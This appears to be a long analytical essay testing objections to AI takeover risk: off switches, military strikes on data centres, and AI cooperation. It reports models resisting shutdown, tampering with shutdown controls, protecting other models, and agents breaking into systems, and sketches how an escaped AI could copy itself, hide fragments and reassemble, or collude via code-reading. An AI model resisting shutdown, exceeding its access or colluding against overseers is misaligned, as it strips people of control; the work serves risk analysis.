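Dependence on human labour would not restrain an imprudent AI either. An agent whose goal ends with its current task does not need a power station next year. Another might want to survive but misjudge how much it relies on people, or obey a human who does not care what happens afterwards. RAND thought that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, so recklessness seems more likely to kill a great many people, and perhaps shut down the AI in the process, than to kill everyone.

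The protection against extinction will also end if AI becomes self-sufficient, and people may be able to see this coming. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If robots improve quickly but few are humanoid, he will take that as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra wants someone to map every stage of AI production, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and repeat the exercise as automation spreads. Such a map would give good warning of a robot workforce, but it might give very little if a superintelligence found a way to build its own machines in a laboratory.

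## Testing the claim that people could switch it off

An AI that depends on human labour also depends on electricity that people control, so the obvious defence is to cut the power. Alan Turing mentioned this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of May 1951, while explaining why people dislike the idea of thinking machines, not as a proposed safeguard. He said that such a machine might think better than we do, and that even if we could keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might overtake us too, but that the danger from machines was much closer and would probably come within a thousand years if it came at all.

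Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligence would already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it, because it could not achieve its objective while switched off, not because it wanted to live. He says we could no more switch it off than beat the Go-playing program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

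Russell's point about motive follows from instrumental convergence. His claim that the AI would succeed relies mostly on the definition of superintelligence, and the comparison with Go leaves out people's head start. Go players normally start on equal terms, but people start out owning the AI's computers, the building and the power supply. A weaker Go player can beat a much stronger opponent if allowed to put enough stones on the board before the match begins. So it matters how big people's head start is and whether they keep it.

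### A reason to leave the switch alone

Russell's reply assumes that the AI is sure of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

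Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A human who knows which it is will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore does better if it leaves the switch alone. If the human presses it, the robot learns that it was about to make a mistake.

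Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot acts on its own best guess, it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so it has no reason to wait for a human who does worse than that.

With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that favours acting will wait for a human's decision only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99 per cent sure that its action is good, the human has to be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving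 car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not be able to switch the car off.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what its owner wants, because such a robot will seldom propose anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this drawback grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

The model's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to serve the human. A paperclip maximizer that sees someone reach for its switch learns that people object to its plans, but this gives it no reason to make fewer paperclips. The game is therefore a guide to building an AI that would accept being switched off, but it doesn't show that people could stop an AI that already has the wrong goal.

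The model also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know from that source, and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a later version by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), lets the AI know things that the human does not. They find that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, someone who sees an alarming error message might stop a program that the AI knows is working. Letting the two communicate can make the AI defer less often if the channel is limited. This is a problem for the off-switch objection, because a superintelligence would know a great deal that its operators did not.

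*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) warns that it would be risky to build robots with a learning method that ignores uncertainty. If people sometimes make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

### What a request to stop tells an AI

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its off button. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results and doesn't mind tampering with the button.

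Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something revolting it finds on a walk, but when he tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. The dog doesn't always obey, but its disobedience doesn't put his life at risk. An AI that cared about human wishes might likewise prefer to work until someone asked it to stop. An urgent request would also be evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An AI that didn't care about people would ignore all this, but Thorstad says anyone who expects such an AI has to argue for it separately.

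The comparison helps Thorstad only if training gives an AI something like a dog's concern for its owner. Another approach, which tries not to rely on such concern, is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents. In the training games, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the game last longer. It learns to choose between the shorter and longer game at random, and then to collect as many coins as it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that it will often choose the short game, no matter how many more coins the long one offers. That is a real drawback, but it might be worth accepting in a system that would otherwise be hard to stop.

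### Do agents stop when someone asks?

The best-known experiment comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

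Much of this resistance disappeared when the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown. GPT-5's rate fell to zero and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's fell only to 72 per cent. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then found wording that removed the behaviour entirely in three leading models. The new prompt also explained how to shut down. The models complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. He adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task, in which carrying on would have caused no harm, and that only one of the 13 models was hard to correct.

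These results are evidence against a survival instinct in the models, but Russell's argument doesn't require one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing roughly what he predicted. More reassuringly, the models nearly always followed clear instructions. Today's models mostly seem to put an explicit order above finishing the job, though this could change as developers train them on longer and harder jobs.

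*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks, which addresses one of Thorstad's complaints. The team took records of partly finished computer tasks, inserted a request to stop, and gave each record to a model to see what it would do next. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with six versions of the request at ten points in each task. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their authorised operator.

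The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on a set of software repairs, 1.4 per cent of tests based on real developers' conversations, and 3.6 per cent of tests based on Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks an agent does by typing commands. Grok 4.6 did not exceed 0.4 per cent in any of the three. Its predecessor was the worst model in the Palisade experiment. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the improvement suggests that developers can train this behaviour away.

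Some agents kept working after confirming that a request was genuine. In the tests based on developers' conversations, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. In another test, the model Kimi K3 checked a request and then postponed the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". In the other two sets, most agents that failed to stop carried on with the task, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

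Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they planted a fake stop order in a file or search result that the agent would read. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 show why the check is useful.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Obeyed a false order (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
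| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

An agent should not stop just because a stranger has hidden an instruction in a spreadsheet. Fable 5 almost never stopped for these fake requests, but when it had no way to verify a request, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore a reasonable response to requests that could be fake, and operators can reduce it by proving who they are.

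*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examined what leads agents to overstep in this way. Ten models were given office tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as tampering with the controls that were due to shut a machine down, or taking another team's budget. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not work, while telling agents that the task was critical had no comparable effect. An agent ordered to shut down in the middle of a task is in much the same position as one whose official procedure cannot work, because it cannot both obey and finish.

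An operator might also ask one AI to shut down another. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human loyalty or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Either tendency would weaken any plan that relies on AI systems to police each other.

All of these experiments test whether an agent will cooperate with being stopped. Operators normally don't need that cooperation, because they can end the program or turn off the computer. An agent's refusal becomes dangerous if the agent can also prevent them from doing so, or if something else does.

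### What makes a system hard to unplug

An AI is harder to switch off when many copies of it are running. Engineers run important services on many machines, often in several places, so that a power cut at one site will not interrupt them. If one company runs all the copies of a model, it can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But some developers publish their models as files for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy can turn it off, but nobody can recall the files, and the developer cannot turn off every copy. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of non-compliance in the *ShutdownMod* tests, is one of these downloadable models.

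Speed and concealment can leave people too little time to react. A program can do a great deal of harm while its operators are asleep or in a meeting, and it gains more time if they don't notice the harm or mistake it for a fault or an attack by human hackers. This already applies to some of today's agents. The rogue agent that tried to plant malware in a real program fooled the student who caught it into thinking he was dealing with a person.

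People may be able to switch a system off but unwilling to do so because they depend on it, as with a bank that is too big to fail. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, in which 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 per cent did so daily. When one companion app stopped working, some members of an online group for its users described symptoms of withdrawal. AISI also reports that AI agents are increasingly part of critical infrastructure and handle transfers of valuable assets. Most organisations could probably still manage without AI agents for a few weeks, but this will become harder as they lose the staff who used to do the work.

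A system that people depend on will also have defenders. Customers may complain, investors may sue, and politicians may warn that a foreign rival will not stop. The AI would not need to plan any of this, because people may already be protecting it as a useful product. A much more capable AI might defend itself with propaganda or by threatening to attack other computer systems, but today's AIs mostly benefit from people who defend them for their own reasons.

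### Could it copy itself elsewhere?

If an AI could set up copies on computers its owner did not control, switching it off would stop only the original. To set up a copy, the AI would have to obtain its own files and some money, rent or break into other computers, start running there, and keep its access.

AISI tests simplified versions of these steps. On 11 of its tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing.

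A model with a perfect score on these tests might still be unable to copy itself in practice, and might not try to without being asked. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to do so spontaneously. But these results are more than a year old and models are improving quickly, so the results should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

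### When companies did stop their systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies were able to pause training or testing of their models several times. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, it moved to contain them. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

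OpenAI stopped another training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. Within days it said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this broader pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

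These examples support the sceptics. Two companies stopped valuable work despite heavy pressure to compete, and they did not need their AI's cooperation. But training runs and tests are the easiest things to stop, because the company controls the computers and customers do not yet rely on the results.

Detection was slower. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April, so the earliest break-in may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

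These delays help in judging how well the off switch would work against a more capable AI. The off-switch objection is sound as long as people can find and shut down a rogue agent clearly faster than it can set up a lasting copy somewhere else. An agent that needed a month to do this would probably have been too slow in July, but one that needed only a weekend would have had time to spare. Companies could plant harmless rogue agents in their own systems and time how long their staff take to find them, while testers track how quickly new models can complete every step of copying themselves.

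Even fast detection only helps if whoever controls the computers is willing to turn them off. If a copy were in a data centre whose owner or government wanted to keep it running, other countries would have to persuade them or use force.

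## Testing the claim that weapons could stop it

If the owner of a data centre refuses to turn off a dangerous AI, somebody else could destroy the building. The AI might be a better strategist than any general, but that would not make the building physically stronger. The most capable AI systems run in large data centres that satellites can see, and much of the equipment that powers and cools the chips stands outdoors. In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, as saying that an attacker who knocks out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline.

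The chance of stopping an AI by attacking it depends on how many places it is running in. Suppose each attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the copy at its target, independently of the others. If the AI runs at three sites, the chance of destroying every copy is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86 per cent. At a hundred sites, it falls to 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, even if the attackers know every location. The objection therefore needs separate tests for an AI at a few known sites and an AI that has already spread.

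### Data centres under fire in 2026

A war has already shown how well data centres withstand attack. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

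The strikes interrupted the buildings' power and damaged them, as did water from the firefighting. AWS divides each region into zones, each with its own data centres, so that one zone can fail without stopping the rest. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline, and banks, payment services and delivery apps had outages. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region went down. At the end of that month, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

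This supports the first half of the objection. Drones disabled an entire cloud region for months, even though AWS had designed it to survive the loss of a zone.

After the damage in March, AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move to other regions, and most had done so before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Others later rebuilt their services from backups. The data AWS permanently lost existed nowhere else. An AI with a working copy in another country would also have survived these attacks, and it might have moved in much less time than the customers had.

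Iran's strikes are weak evidence of whether a government would dare to bomb a data centre in a country it was at peace with, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI. The strikes have also given owners a reason to make their data centres harder to hit. The UAE is considering dispersing the sites of a major AI project and building some of it underground.

### Threatening a rival's AI project

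*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments could use this vulnerability to keep one another from racing to build a superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They conclude that other states will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this has less reason to start. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

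Hendrycks and his co-authors put bombing late in their plan, and they think missiles will probably be unnecessary. A state would begin by spying on the developers. It might then secretly sabotage a training run, for instance by making chips fail more often, which the victim could mistake for bad luck because training is unpredictable. Open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missiles against the data centre or its power station. As a last resort, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

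They also doubt that anyone could build a safe bunker. Putting a very large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be hard to cool and harder to enlarge. A rival could sabotage it during the years of construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

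This is a good argument that no state could protect a huge, conspicuous AI project from a determined great power. But deterrence also requires the rival to know which projects are dangerous, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better training method could make an AI far more capable without any new construction. A data centre that trains a superintelligence may also look, from above, much like one that runs a shopping website. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI programs that would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it kept to agreed limits, though they admit that such inspectors are speculative.

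In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn that the rules of engagement are far less clear. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but it is much harder to say which training run justifies an airstrike. A government that guesses wrong could start a war over a harmless product, or wait until a dangerous one is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to the debate, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the threats will come anyway and that the right agreements could make them less dangerous. They may be right about the threats, but that does not show the agreements would hold in a crisis.

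Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for a willingness to bomb rogue data centres relies on a similar assumption. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, spells out the assumption that there must be a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence. Both MAIM and Yudkowsky's proposal would use force before a superintelligence exists, so neither gives much support to the idea of bombing one afterwards.

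### An AI that has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines this harder case. Vermeer imagines a rogue AI that is spreading around the world, threatens a catastrophe very soon, and can function without human maintainers. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He excludes missile strikes on power stations and computing centres because he initially judged that they would be difficult to carry out on a global scale, which leaves three options.

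#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse. Wires and circuits on the ground pick up the pulse like aerials, and the sudden voltage can disrupt or destroy the devices they belong to. The standard estimate of the strongest field is 50,000 volts per metre. An aerial one centimetre long would then receive

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

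which could be enough to ruin small components. Longer wires pick up more.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, which would leave 50 volts in the same aerial, and concrete also helps. Many devices already have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks that large computing centres may be especially well shielded, and that nobody can find out what a pulse would do to them without setting one off.

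The number of warheads is another obstacle. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field stays above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150.

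There would have to be gaps between them, of unknown length, because each explosion disturbs the part of the atmosphere that generates the pulse.

A pulse might work better against power grids than against chips. It could cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it could recover before people regained the power and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear states would also see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. Where the targets are known, he would rather cut the power to a group of data centres or a whole region.

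#### Shutting down the internet

A rogue AI might use the internet to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer describes three ways to cut off its internet access.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, each of which announces to its neighbours the addresses it can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same moment, and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. The AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

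It would be easier to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other computers keep temporary copies of the information, so lookups would fail gradually after an attack, but Vermeer expects most to fail after a day. However, domain names exist mainly because people find numbers hard to remember, and an AI could store the numbers and keep using the internet.

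The last method is to disconnect the cables. More than 1,500 exchange points link networks to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and technology companies' private cables would still work, and a thorough disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

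Even a partial shutdown of the internet could slow the AI's spread and make its copies harder to coordinate, which might help a great deal if people had another way to remove them. But the shutdown itself would not remove any copies. It would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the machinery that runs water and power plants, and people would have to organise the AI's removal without the internet.

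#### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer also considers two kinds of program that would fight the rogue AI inside the computers it has taken over. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Both would have to be expert at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks people could probably manage this, because a world with such a rogue AI would already have the technology. The vermin would also need to keep changing to avoid deletion. Their makers would want a way to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. While they ran, the vermin would take computing power from the hospitals and businesses that owned the machines.

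The hunter/killer has to be strong enough to win and still obey its makers, and Vermeer is not sure it can do both. Rules that keep it under control may slow it down against an opponent that has none. Its best advantage is hardware, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on stolen machines. If more computing power reliably makes an AI more capable, this advantage might make up for the restrictions. Vermeer gives this approach a somewhat better chance than the other two, though he calls it highly speculative. Some models also reportedly tend to protect other models, which is another reason for caution.

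Vermeer suggests that a government using all three might send in the AI tools first, then restrict the internet, and keep the nuclear option for last. He still judges that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, but this conclusion applies only to sudden action by one country. He says that governments with plans and partners already in place could respond locally in many countries at once, with less damage and perhaps a better chance of success.

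### Knowing whom to attack

A government also has to know that its enemy is an AI. Beginning in the spring of 2025, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times to test how officials might handle this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest mostly researchers. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

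Each run began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks abroad. The organisers did not say who was responsible, and the players debated this in every run because their best responses to the possible culprits were incompatible. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they might want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

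In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun taking control of factories. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They also did not know what the agents wanted or how to communicate with them.

The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and decided how far the AI had spread, so the exercise does not show how hard it would be to identify a real attacker. But a week of uncertainty is realistic, since even OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until nine days after it began. A more capable AI could make identification harder by imitating a foreign state's hackers. If the United States then mobilised against China, it would antagonise the country whose help it most needed.

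The players found some measures that made sense whoever was attacking, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted a detailed plan for such a crisis, and thought the government had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out.

### Preparing before an attack

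Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, a reviewer of Vermeer's paper, is more hopeful about what preparation could do. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Gruetzemacher argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they can make it depend on things that no amount of intelligence can get around. For example, a program cannot move a steel switch that has no connection to a computer.

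He identifies five things an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. In his examples of preparation, robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this so that new software could not remove it. Large power stations would have physical shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass, and restarting a station would require at least two authorised people on site.

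Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents that move too fast for people to stop, such as many AI systems triggering one another. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings become unsafe. If an AI is deliberately resisting, he wants people to authorise increasingly severe steps, from isolating one system to shutting down networks and finally cutting power and halting production.

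The last of these steps could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to store food and medicine and strengthen supply chains in advance. Leaders who knew their populations could survive a shutdown would be more willing to order one, and an AI weighing its chances would have more reason to expect a shutdown.

Stopping an AI from operating is easier than getting rid of it. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI divides its files among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds signs that people are lifting the restrictions, it reassembles the AI. The surest protection would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks, but he doubts that governments would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

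Physical limits of this kind are the best answer to the view that a superintelligence would inevitably find a way. But an AI could still deceive, bribe or threaten the people who hold the keys. Gruetzemacher accepts this, but he thinks forcing an AI to rely on persuasion would be a real gain, because persuasion is uncertain and people might report it. His plan is still mostly an outline and leaves out how to detect a rogue AI and confirm what it is. He also acknowledges that many of the protections would have little effect unless countries adopted them widely. If only some countries fitted such switches, an AI could move to the others.

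### When force would work

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it is already capable but still depends on computers that people can identify. Weapons are most likely to stop it during this period. As with the off switch, people have to act before the AI finishes copying itself elsewhere, but they also need permission to attack. If detection takes days and a missile takes half an hour, faster missiles will make almost no difference. Better monitoring and an agreement on who may give the order would help much more.

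During that same period, the operator could usually cut the power. A missile is useful mainly when the operator refuses to do so or has lost control of the building. If the operator refuses, the case probably involves a government that values the AI and has an army to defend it, perhaps with nuclear weapons. A technically easy attack could then start a war, and the attacking government would have to be very sure that the AI was dangerous and that no copy existed elsewhere.

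## Testing the claim that smart agents cannot cooperate: the theory

An AI might survive an otherwise fatal attack on its data centre if other AIs hid its files or lent it computers. Some people think such help is unlikely because clever agents will always see that betrayal pays. Others think it unlikely because AIs with different goals are natural enemies, competing for the same resources. These arguments need separate answers, because agents who share a goal may still betray each other, as when business partners steal from their own firm, and agents who are hostile can still cooperate, as when countries that dislike each other trade.

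### When betrayal pays

The argument that betrayal is advantageous comes from the prisoner's dilemma. This is the best-known example of a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, even though all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Suppose two AIs have agreed to hide each other's files from their owners. Each must decide whether to keep the agreement without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how well each outcome serves each AI's goals.

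| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A betrays | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by betraying B and only 3 by cooperating. If B betrays, A gets 1 by betraying too and nothing by cooperating. So A does better by betraying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both betray and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Greater intelligence only helps them see this sooner. The objection is right if two strangers meet once and cannot make binding promises.

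Partners who expect to meet again have more to lose. Suppose each AI cooperates until the other betrays it, and then betrays the other in every later round. Let *w* be the weight each AI gives to the next round compared with the present one, which could simply be the chance that there is a next round. Cooperating throughout is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*<sup>2</sup> + … = 3/(1 − *w*),

while betraying now is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good if

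*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two AIs might each score 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while an AI that betrays a cooperating partner scores 5. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, and a betrayed AI never cooperates again, each AI can expect 30 points from continued cooperation and only 14 from betraying in the first round. Intelligence helps the AIs cooperate here, because a short-sighted agent would betray its partner for the immediate 5 points.

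*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) makes the same point about collusion, which it defines as several actors departing from the rules together to gain an advantage at others' expense. Collusion can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents in repeated games, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Constant betrayal is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

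The calculation assumes that the victim notices a betrayal at once. If the victim takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat collects 5 in each round, and cooperation holds only if *w*<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 0.5. With a delay of ten rounds, *w* has to be at least 0.93. AIs that were good at hiding things from people might also be good at hiding them from each other, which would make their agreements harder to keep.

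A known ending is a bigger problem. If both AIs know which round is the last, they will betray each other in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, so they will betray each other then too, and so on back to the first round. A successful takeover might be such a last round. Once people had lost, the stronger AI might be able to destroy the weaker one, and an AI that expected this would have a reason not to join. This is the strongest form of the betrayal argument. To overcome it, the AIs would need promises that held even after they stopped needing each other.

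### Programs that read each other's code

Programs, unlike people, might be able to check each other's promises by reading each other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a pair of programs is in *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

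The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays it. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else is betrayed and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even if they will never meet again.

But if one programmer adds a comment, a note that the computer ignores, the texts no longer match and the programs betray each other. A rule like this might work among thousands of copies of one model, but it would be useless between AIs from different companies.

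*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses mathematical proof instead. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it betrays. It might seem that two FairBots would each wait for the other to commit first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they do not:

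1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there were a proof of P, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This follows from FairBot's code, so it is possible to prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a suitable formal system can prove a statement of that form, it can also prove P itself.
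4. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

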